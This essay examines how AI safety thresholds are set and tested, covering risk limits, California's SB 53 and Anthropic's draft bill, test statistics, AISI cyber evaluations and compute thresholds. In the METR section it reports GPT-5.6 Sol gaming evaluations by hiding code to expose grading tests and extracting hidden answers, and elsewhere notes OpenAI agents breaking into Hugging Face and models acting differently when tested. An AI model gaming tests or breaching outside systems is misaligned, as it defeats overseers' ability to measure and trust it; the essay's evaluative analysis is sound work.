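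p < F / (F + P)

If a false pass is 99 times as bad as a false fail, the limit is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 percent. Suppose that 5 percent of all systems are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 systems, both at these rates and if the test later catches only 70 percent of the dangerous ones, perhaps because developers have learned to train for it.

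| | Test catches 90% | Test catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems that pass, out of 500 | 50 | 150 |
| Safe systems that pass, out of 9,500 | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Share of passing systems that are dangerous | 0.58% | 1.72% |

A system that passes the better test has a less than 1 percent chance of being dangerous, which meets the limit. A system that passes the weaker test does not meet it, although the threshold, the certificate and the treatment of safe systems are the same. To meet the limit, a test must catch at least about 83 percent of dangerous systems. That requirement rises if dangerous systems become more common. If one in ten systems were dangerous instead of one in twenty, a system that passed the test that catches 90 percent would still have a 1.2 percent chance of being dangerous.

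When a test gives a score, the limit on risk applies to systems scoring at the threshold, not to the average of all systems that pass. Suppose the limit is 1 percent, and systems scoring just above the threshold are dangerous 3 percent of the time, while the average among all passing systems is 0.5 percent. The threshold is too loose because the borderline systems exceed the limit, even though higher-scoring systems bring the average below it.

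The calculation is simple, but someone first has to decide how many delayed medicines or lost products are as bad as one disaster. The public suffers most of the harm from a false pass, but much of the loss from a false fail falls on the developer. If a false pass is a million times as bad as a false fail, the model should pass only if the probability that it is dangerous is below about one in a million. No existing test of an AI model can show that the probability is that low, so the developer has to reduce the possible harm instead, for example by restricting who can use the model.

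### A threshold fixed before the trial

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It was the first device of its kind to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. The program either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another screening in 12 months.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and could analyse 819, of whom 198 had more than mild disease according to a specialist reading centre. The trial plan required *sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients that the program catches, to exceed 85 percent, and *specificity*, the share of healthy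 patients that it clears, to exceed 82.5 percent. Both thresholds were set in advance. The program achieved 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity. The FDA's announcement gives slightly different figures, 87.4 and 89.5 percent.

Setting the requirements before the results were known mattered because Abràmoff had founded the company that makes the program. If he had set them afterwards, nobody could have ruled out that he chose ones the results already met. The sensitivity result still passed only narrowly. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be below the required 85 percent. A larger sample would have given a clearer answer.

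Human performance would have been a lenient standard here. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly had average sensitivities of 33, 34 and 73 percent. A program with a sensitivity of 75 percent would have exceeded all three averages while missing a quarter of the cases.

At the trial's rates, about 4.3 percent of the patients whom the program cleared had the disease. Under the cost rule, clearing them makes sense only if a missed case is less than about 22 times as bad as a needless referral. That is plausible for patients who return for another test a year later, but much less plausible for those who never come back.

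### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A *risk threshold* directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example that an AI system must not increase the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* limits what the model can do, regardless of how likely anyone is to misuse it.

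In principle, a risk threshold is better than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself. Koessler and colleagues observe that AI companies tend to ask whether an ability could cause a disaster and neglect how likely that is, which can make a capability threshold too strict. Companies may also set thresholds for hacking and persuasion at very different levels of risk without noticing. Stating risk thresholds in expected deaths or dollar losses would make the mismatch visible, and would make it harder for a company to see the estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

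The argument against relying on risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risk well. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A company that wants to release a model can also choose a low estimate at every uncertain step. Koessler and colleagues suggest making this harder by having different assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one person can control the overall estimate.

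One recommended approach is for a company or regulator to define a tolerable risk, map the routes from a model's abilities to harm, and then look for the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases its decisions mainly on it. The risk estimate informs these decisions but does not determine them. This seems right for now, though the uncertainty remains, since a capability threshold derived from a poor risk estimate is no more accurate than the estimate. The company gains a number it can test a model against and a written reason for that number that others can challenge.

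The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has similar requirements. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain why the tiers are appropriate and leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that may fail. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Code contains no figure for acceptable risk, so each developer proposes its own thresholds, and their wording varies a good deal.

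### Where experts agree

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, an Oxford white paper by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), reports experts' views on how to choose thresholds. The researchers invited 379 people from government, companies, universities and civil society in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

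They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They supported panels that include companies, governments, researchers and affected people (1.08).

Participants agreed much less on how to justify a number. Expert opinion, figures from other industries and cost-benefit analysis received similar, lukewarm support as a basis for risk thresholds (0.59 to 0.63). They agreed somewhat more strongly (0.82) that figures from other industries may not suit AI. For capability thresholds, they preferred analysing how an attack might happen (1.05) to measuring how much a model helps people in practice (0.61) or working back from a tolerable risk (0.54). The average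 response was zero on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should be automatically barred from release.

Participants disagreed most about training compute. Those from companies tended to oppose using it to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others tended to support it (0.79). Company staff made up only about a fifth of those who named their sector, so this difference is based on few people. Schuett and colleagues also didn't ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have suggested that they are.

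### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American lawmakers have put numbers on catastrophe without waiting for experts to agree. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the wording. Other bills used other figures:

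| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What the figures help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Whether a developer may release a model |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Whether a developer may release a model |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Which risks a developer must assess and disclose |
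| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Which risks a developer must assess and disclose |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Whether a court may block a model |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, gives a casualty figure of 100 people. By September, the figure is 50 in the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). The second analysis lists many changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents, but it does not list the lower casualty figure, which widens the bill. The committee does justify the kinds of harm that the law covers. Following the advice of Bommasani and colleagues to concentrate on marginal risk, it argues that for weapons, cyberattacks and crimes without human oversight, models now supply abilities that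 used to require an expert. Its discussion of scope contains no comparable argument for 50 people or for $1 billion.

Nobody seems to have calculated the two figures together. A billion dollars for 50 people is $20 million per person, and for 100 people it is $10 million. Either might be defensible, since the US Department of Transportation has recently valued a prevented death at about $13 million, but the legislature halved the number of people without changing the dollar amount. The best available explanation is probably the one in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), which describes the thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and industry, which wanted them higher.

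The figures also cover only half of a risk threshold, because they set how severe the harm must be but not how likely. For likelihood, SB 53 uses only the words "foreseeable and material". A 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths means more expected deaths than a 90 percent chance of 60, and the law leaves the developer to decide whether the 1 percent risk is material.

This vagueness does limited damage in SB 53, because the definition mainly determines what developers must write about. The same figures mattered much more in a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of a Politico report from 16 October 2026, the government could block a model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk above the California figures. The risk would have to come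 from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge.

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026) reports that in June the company wanted governments to be able to stop models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The later draft replaced "catastrophic" with a number and "significant" with "imminent". The second change is arguably more restrictive, because a model that would probably help someone build a weapon next year poses a significant risk, but a judge might not call that risk imminent.

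Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act against a model likely to kill only a few people, and that the draft's three categories leave out harms such as fraud. The draft covers fewer types of harm than California's SB 53, whose definition also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and theft and extortion by a model acting without human oversight.

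Mowshowitz tests the figures against a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so he argues that the incident would not have met the thresholds, although any reasonable person would want it reported. This is a strong objection to using the figures as a reporting threshold. It is a weaker objection to using them for the power to block, which depends on what a model might do next, because a break-in that caused little damage could still be good evidence of a billion-dollar risk. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, adds that the draft separately requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and reaches outside systems.

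Cimino defended the numbers by saying that Anthropic had taken them directly from California law, though he conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. His defence gives their source but no reason for choosing them, and California had used them for a different purpose, to define what companies should write about. How broad that definition is matters little, whereas a condition for stopping a model determines whether the government can act at all.

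Reactions were mixed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026) ("Anthropic will rewrite part of its AI bill after criticism") that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, thought the proposal did too little for public safety. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, complained that it would cover too many start-ups. His objection concerns the scope threshold, so Anthropic could address it and still lower the catastrophe figures.

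### A provisional number or a better one later

The July committee analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report on the dilemma behind these choices: early rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he thought the bill lacked an empirical basis and could give the public a false sense of security.

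The best reason to set a provisional threshold is that, without a public one, a company chooses its level of risk privately. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk. For rare disasters, the missing data may never arrive, or may come only from a disaster. A provisional threshold can help produce data, because developers have to run the same test and record the results, including near misses.

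The case for waiting is strongest where a threshold would be hard to change later. Companies build products around a threshold, and other lawmakers copy it. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion moved from a disclosure law into a draft federal power to block models in only about a year, and the main argument for them was that they were already law. A bad threshold can also be worse than none if the public takes a pass as proof of safety.

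Whether to set a threshold now or wait for better data depends on how much harm a false pass and a false fail would each do. If a false fail means only more testing or paperwork but a false pass could kill many people, even a poorly supported threshold is worth having now. If a false fail would keep a useful medical product from patients, and the harm from a false pass would be modest and quick to show up, a regulator can reasonably wait for a trial, provided someone is running one. In intermediate cases, the regulator can attach a mild consequence to failing an uncertain threshold, such as a second test or an outside review, and hold off on a ban until the evidence improves. Whoever sets a provisional threshold should publish the reasoning and a review date with it, so that anyone who wants to reuse it can see what it was for.

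## What evidence counts as a pass

Suppose the regulator of medical chatbots sets a limit of one missed emergency in 100, and a developer claims a pass after running 100 simulated emergencies without a miss. A chatbot that misses 2 percent of emergencies, twice the limit, would still have about a 13 percent chance of producing that result. Whether the result is enough for a pass depends on how many trials the developer has to run, how confident the regulator needs to be, what counts as a failure, and what happens if the developer wants to try again. The limit specifies none of these, so two regulators with the same limit can reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot.

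### The zero-failure test

The simplest rule passes a system only if it completes a set number of trials without any failure. If a system fails a proportion p of the time and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator wants this chance to be small for any system at or over the limit. If the limit is 1 percent and the regulator accepts a 5 percent chance of passing a system that is exactly at it, the test needs

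0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

which means 299 trials. A system that passes has shown a failure rate below 1 percent "with 95 percent confidence". This phrase does not mean that the system is 95 percent likely to be safe. It means that a system at the limit or worse would pass at most 5 percent of the time.

A stricter limit requires proportionally more trials. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 failure-free trials, and showing that it is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000. Dividing 3 by the limit gives a good approximation. A higher confidence level also requires more trials. For the 1 percent limit, 50 percent confidence takes 69 failure-free trials, and 99 percent confidence takes 459.

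The zero-failure test can fail systems that are well within the limit. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 0.017 percent, nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

The regulator can reduce these false fails by allowing some failures in a longer test. Under every rule in this table, a system that fails exactly 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing the test.

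| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | over 99% |

Simulating a thousand conversations costs a chatbot developer little, so the last rule is probably the best one here. If each trial needed a patient or a laboratory, the regulator might have to accept a shorter test and more false fails.

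The regulator also has to choose the rule before the test starts. Suppose a developer sees one failure in 299 trials and asks to run another 174, so that the regulator can apply the rule for 473. Allowing this would give the developer two chances to pass. A system that fails exactly 1 percent of the time would have about a 7.6 percent chance of passing, instead of 5 percent.

### Trying again

Repeating the whole test weakens it further. If a system at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. Without any change to the system, it is more likely than not to have passed by the fourteenth attempt.

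A developer can get the same advantage without a retest. It can privately test five nearly identical versions of a model and submit the one that did best, or hire five auditors and publish the most favourable report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of independent audits for AI companies, with standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also proposes that auditors be able to choose the measures themselves instead of checking the ones a company has picked.

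Banning retests would be too harsh, since a chatbot with a failure rate of 0.5 percent fails the 299-trial test 78 percent of the time. A better rule would require developers to register every attempt in advance and would make each attempt harder to pass. If a developer may try up to five times, requiring 459 trials without a failure in each attempt keeps the overall chance of passing a system at the limit just under 5 percent. A system that the developer has really improved deserves another test, but with new questions, because a developer who has seen the failures can correct those answers without fixing the underlying weakness.

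### When trials are not independent

This arithmetic assumes that each trial adds new information. AI tests often break that assumption because rewording an old question takes much less work than writing a new one. Suppose a developer writes 30 emergencies, each in ten different wordings. That makes 300 conversations, but a chatbot that fails to recognise a stroke in one wording will often fail in the other nine.

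*GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, applies a formula from survey research to estimate how much information is lost in this way. The formula gives the *design effect* as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so the 300 conversations give as much information as about 81 independent ones. A run with no failures then shows only that the failure rate is below about 3.6 percent, which is too weak for a limit of 1 percent. If all ten wordings always succeed or fail together, the conversations count as only 30 trials, and the upper bound rises to 9.5 percent. The formula describes averages, so it is only a rough guide for rare failures.

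*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) compares two ways of calculating the standard error, a measure of how uncertain a score is, on two popular benchmarks. Accounting for related questions could make the standard error more than three times as large. Because it shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, a developer would need about nine times as many questions to make up for a threefold increase.

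Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model's score can change when it is tested twice on the same questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, warns that this change can be larger than the reported gap between two models. Repeated runs help measure this randomness, but they do not show how the model would do on other questions.

A better formula for the confidence interval helps only partly. *Position* (2025) advises against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations with groups of related questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. A regulator who wants something simpler can count groups instead of questions and require 299 separately written emergencies, each used once.

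### Driverless cars and the missing miles

Deaths on real roads are a very direct measure of car safety, but collecting enough data can take years. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the zero-failure formula to calculate that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

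Since even good driverless cars will have some fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also worked out two more realistic tests:

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The true rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
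| A rate 20 percent better than human drivers' | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The mileage in the last row gives the cars an 80 percent chance of passing if they really are 20 percent better than human drivers. Stopping at 5 billion miles would reduce that chance to 50 percent. If the cars were only 5 percent better, the test would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years.

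Lowering the confidence level does not solve the problem. Carmakers sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for individual components, and at that level the zero-failure test would still take about 64 million miles without a death. The standard the cars have to meet also changes during the test. American drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so cars that matched human drivers when a twelve-year test began might be worse by the end. A developer would also update the software many times over those years, and someone would have to decide whether the old miles still counted.

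Injuries and crashes are common enough to be usable proxies, although many go unreported. Fortune (2016) quotes Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would be too few for statistical conclusions about safety. The first row of the table gives smaller figures for injuries and crashes, but they apply only to cars that never have any. Kalra and Paddock conclude that regulators will have to combine test driving with simulations and small pilot programmes, accept that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale, and write rules they can revise as the miles accumulate.

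### Ten attempts at a network attack

Tests of AI models often have far fewer trials than any of these examples, because each trial can be long and expensive. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's computer network. The attack would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The report says that Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had ever completed it.

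The observed success rate is 30 percent, but an exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The 95 percent interval for that result runs from about 26 to 88 percent and overlaps the first one, so on this simulation alone the improvement could easily be due to chance.

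The conclusion that ten attempts can support depends on the standard's wording. If the standard requires safeguards for any model that can complete the attack, three completions are enough to trigger the requirement. If it requires them for models that succeed more than half the time, the older version falls below the threshold and the newer one above it, but neither result is reliable because both intervals include 50 percent. AISI would need many more attempts to distinguish a 30 percent success rate from a 50 percent one with reasonable confidence.

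AISI also recorded how far the model got in each attempt. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps gives more information per attempt, but the steps are not independent trials, since a model that gets stuck at step 10 usually doesn't reach step 11. An average of 22 steps could come from a model that always stops at the same obstacle or from one that sometimes finishes and sometimes fails early, and the second would be much more useful to an attacker.

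### One model, three results

The scoring rule can matter even more than the number of trials. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer.

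METR normally counts cheating as a failure, but it also calculated the result in two other ways. Suppose that a standard required extra safeguards for every model with a time horizon above 24 hours:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Safeguards required, going by the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
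| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range | Yes |

The model, the tasks and the attempts are the same in every row. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest figure is equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

The standard must also specify whether a pass depends on the estimate or on the whole confidence interval. If a developer must show that the time horizon is below 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol's results are not enough under any scoring rule, because even the lowest interval extends to 40 hours. If a regulator must show that it is above 24 hours, neither of the first two results is enough, because both intervals start well below that. Similarly, the retina-screening program described earlier passed on its estimated sensitivity,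 but it would have failed if the whole confidence interval had to meet the threshold.

The right way to count cheating depends on the hazard. Counting it as a failure makes sense if the question is whether a model could do a researcher's job, because a researcher who steals the answer has not done the work. If the hazard is hacking, breaking into the test environment is evidence of the ability being tested for, and a score of zero would hide it. A standard could have testers report cheating separately and review it as a possible sign of danger. It would also need to specify the instructions the model receives, because METR thinks their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

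METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's "critical" level for AI self-improvement. That may well be correct, but METR based the conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, not on the three figures. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but it cautions the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

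Cheating widens these intervals, and so does a shortage of tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures to show where its ability ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones in November 2026. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A test like this is closer to real research, but its result depends on who the judges are, so a standard that used it would have to specify how to choose them and what to do when they disagree.

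Even multiple-choice tests need a rule about how many answers to each question count. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers of less advanced models, leaves its thresholds blank and lists other models' scores as a guide for setting them. Some of those scores are based on a single answer to each question, and others on the most common of 32 answers. If a developer compared its model's single-answer scores with a threshold based on the most common of 32 answers, the model could easily look weaker than the listed models.

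### Why failing to find an ability proves less

Three completions in ten attempts prove that a model can carry out the simulated attack, but ten failures would not prove that it can't, because its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time, for example, has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten attempts. Attackers can also try many more times than testers do. If a model succeeds only 1 percent of the time, an attacker who makes 299 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

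Running more attempts protects only against bad luck. A tester may also miss an ability because the model had too little time or poor tools. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt at the network attack, and the model's results were still improving when it reached that limit. In a separate set of shorter tasks, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the cap. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do.

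A model can also fail a test for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. In April, Claude Mythos Preview could not complete a second AISI simulation, an attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came before them. A month later, the newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so anyone who had treated the earlier failure as evidence of safety would have had to reconsider.

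Positive results have limits as well. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Its success shows that it can attack small, poorly protected networks that someone has already given it access to, but not how it would do against a well-defended company. Unlike a negative result, though, a positive result establishes a minimum level of ability. Better tools or more attempts can only reveal more ability, so they can overturn a negative result but not a genuine positive one.

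To make a negative result more convincing, METR's template advises testers to choose tasks that any dangerous model could do, and then to show that the model cannot do them even with serious help. That help could include extra training on the harmful task, the best available tools, and several copies of the model working together, as an attacker with full access to the model might arrange. Failing an easy task under those conditions is strong evidence, unlike failing a hard task after a few quick attempts, because a model could be dangerous without being able to do the hard task. When the evidence is still too weak to rule out an ability, the template has the developer add safeguards as if the model had it.

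A negative result also needs an expiry date. METR's template calls for repeating the full evaluation at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer holds. Under that rule, a finding that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the industrial attack would have lapsed as soon as Anthropic had a newer version, without AISI having to prove it wrong first.

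## Training compute as a legal threshold

The tests described so far need a finished model, but a law has to establish beforehand which developers must run them. The European Union and California do this with scope thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European threshold is a tenth of California's. France and Germany have pushed to raise it, while Anthropic wants American law to adopt a threshold as low as Europe's.

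### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists of *parameters*, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. For every token the model reads, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total compute C is therefore

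C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold but below California's 10²⁶.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who used the full parameter count would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the model exceeds the European threshold.

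Companies often keep N and D secret, so outsiders may have to estimate compute from the hardware. The LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* does this for Claude Mythos. It assumes a cluster that can perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for three months at 40 percent of its capacity. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, so the total is

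(4 × 10²⁰) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The cluster size, run length and utilisation are all guesses, and an error in any of them changes the estimate proportionally. But the estimate would have to be 13 times too high for the model to fall below California's threshold. The method is good enough for classifying models far from a threshold, but much less useful for those near one.

### What the two lines trigger

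The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. California defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer can dispute only the count. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, which reproduces SB 53's definitions.

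| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Can the developer dispute its effect? | Yes | No |
| Duties for every developer above the line | Notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers |
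| Extra duties for large developers | None | Publish a safety framework and review it every year; send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use |

California counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. The official text, California Legislature's *CA SB53*, requires a safety framework and summaries of internal risk only from large developers.

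The revenue test was a late addition. In July 2025, the privacy committee of the California State Assembly added a threshold of $100 million to protect smaller start-ups, and the legislature had raised it to $500 million by September. A company with $300 million in revenue is therefore exempt from the heavier duties however much compute it uses, as is a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has no sales yet.

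*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois have followed California's model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and describes all of them as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, covered a model above 10²⁶ FLOP only if the compute had cost more than $100 million.

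### The case for compute and the case against

In their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using compute as a threshold. Compute tends to rise with a model's abilities, and more capable models can usually do more harm. It is also inexpensive to measure, can be estimated before training, and can be partly checked by outsiders. Developers can't easily reduce it without giving up some of the model's abilities. Like Bommasani and colleagues, Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter, and to base decisions about safeguards on closer study of the model.

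A compute threshold also exempts small developers without a separate test of their size. If an H100 chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 40 percent of that capacity and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. Few university groups or new companies can spend even $14 million on one model.

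SB 53 reflects the same preferences. Its criteria for yearly review, as the California Department of Technology lists them, favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets all three criteria well, at least compared with a capability test. But a threshold could meet them even if the models above it were no more dangerous than those below it.

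Sara Hooker's main objection, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), is that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. For example, DeepSeek's V3 came out five months after the largest Llama 3.1 and matched or beat it on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the compute. The European threshold covers the Llama model but not V3, which is arguably stronger.

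Hooker is right that the link between compute and risk is unstable, but a scope threshold can work with a weaker link than a pass threshold can, as long as most of the dangerous models are above the threshold. That can stop being true while the number in the law stays the same.

### Two drifts in opposite directions

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed compute threshold becomes too loose over time. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, performance that took 10²⁵ FLOP when a law passed takes about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP (10²⁵ / 3³) three years later. A model trained with just under a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can then do what would once have taken about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The result depends heavily on the rate. If the compute needed only halves each year, the same performance still takes 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. Researchers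 can only estimate the rate, and the rate for general performance may not hold for a particular dangerous ability.

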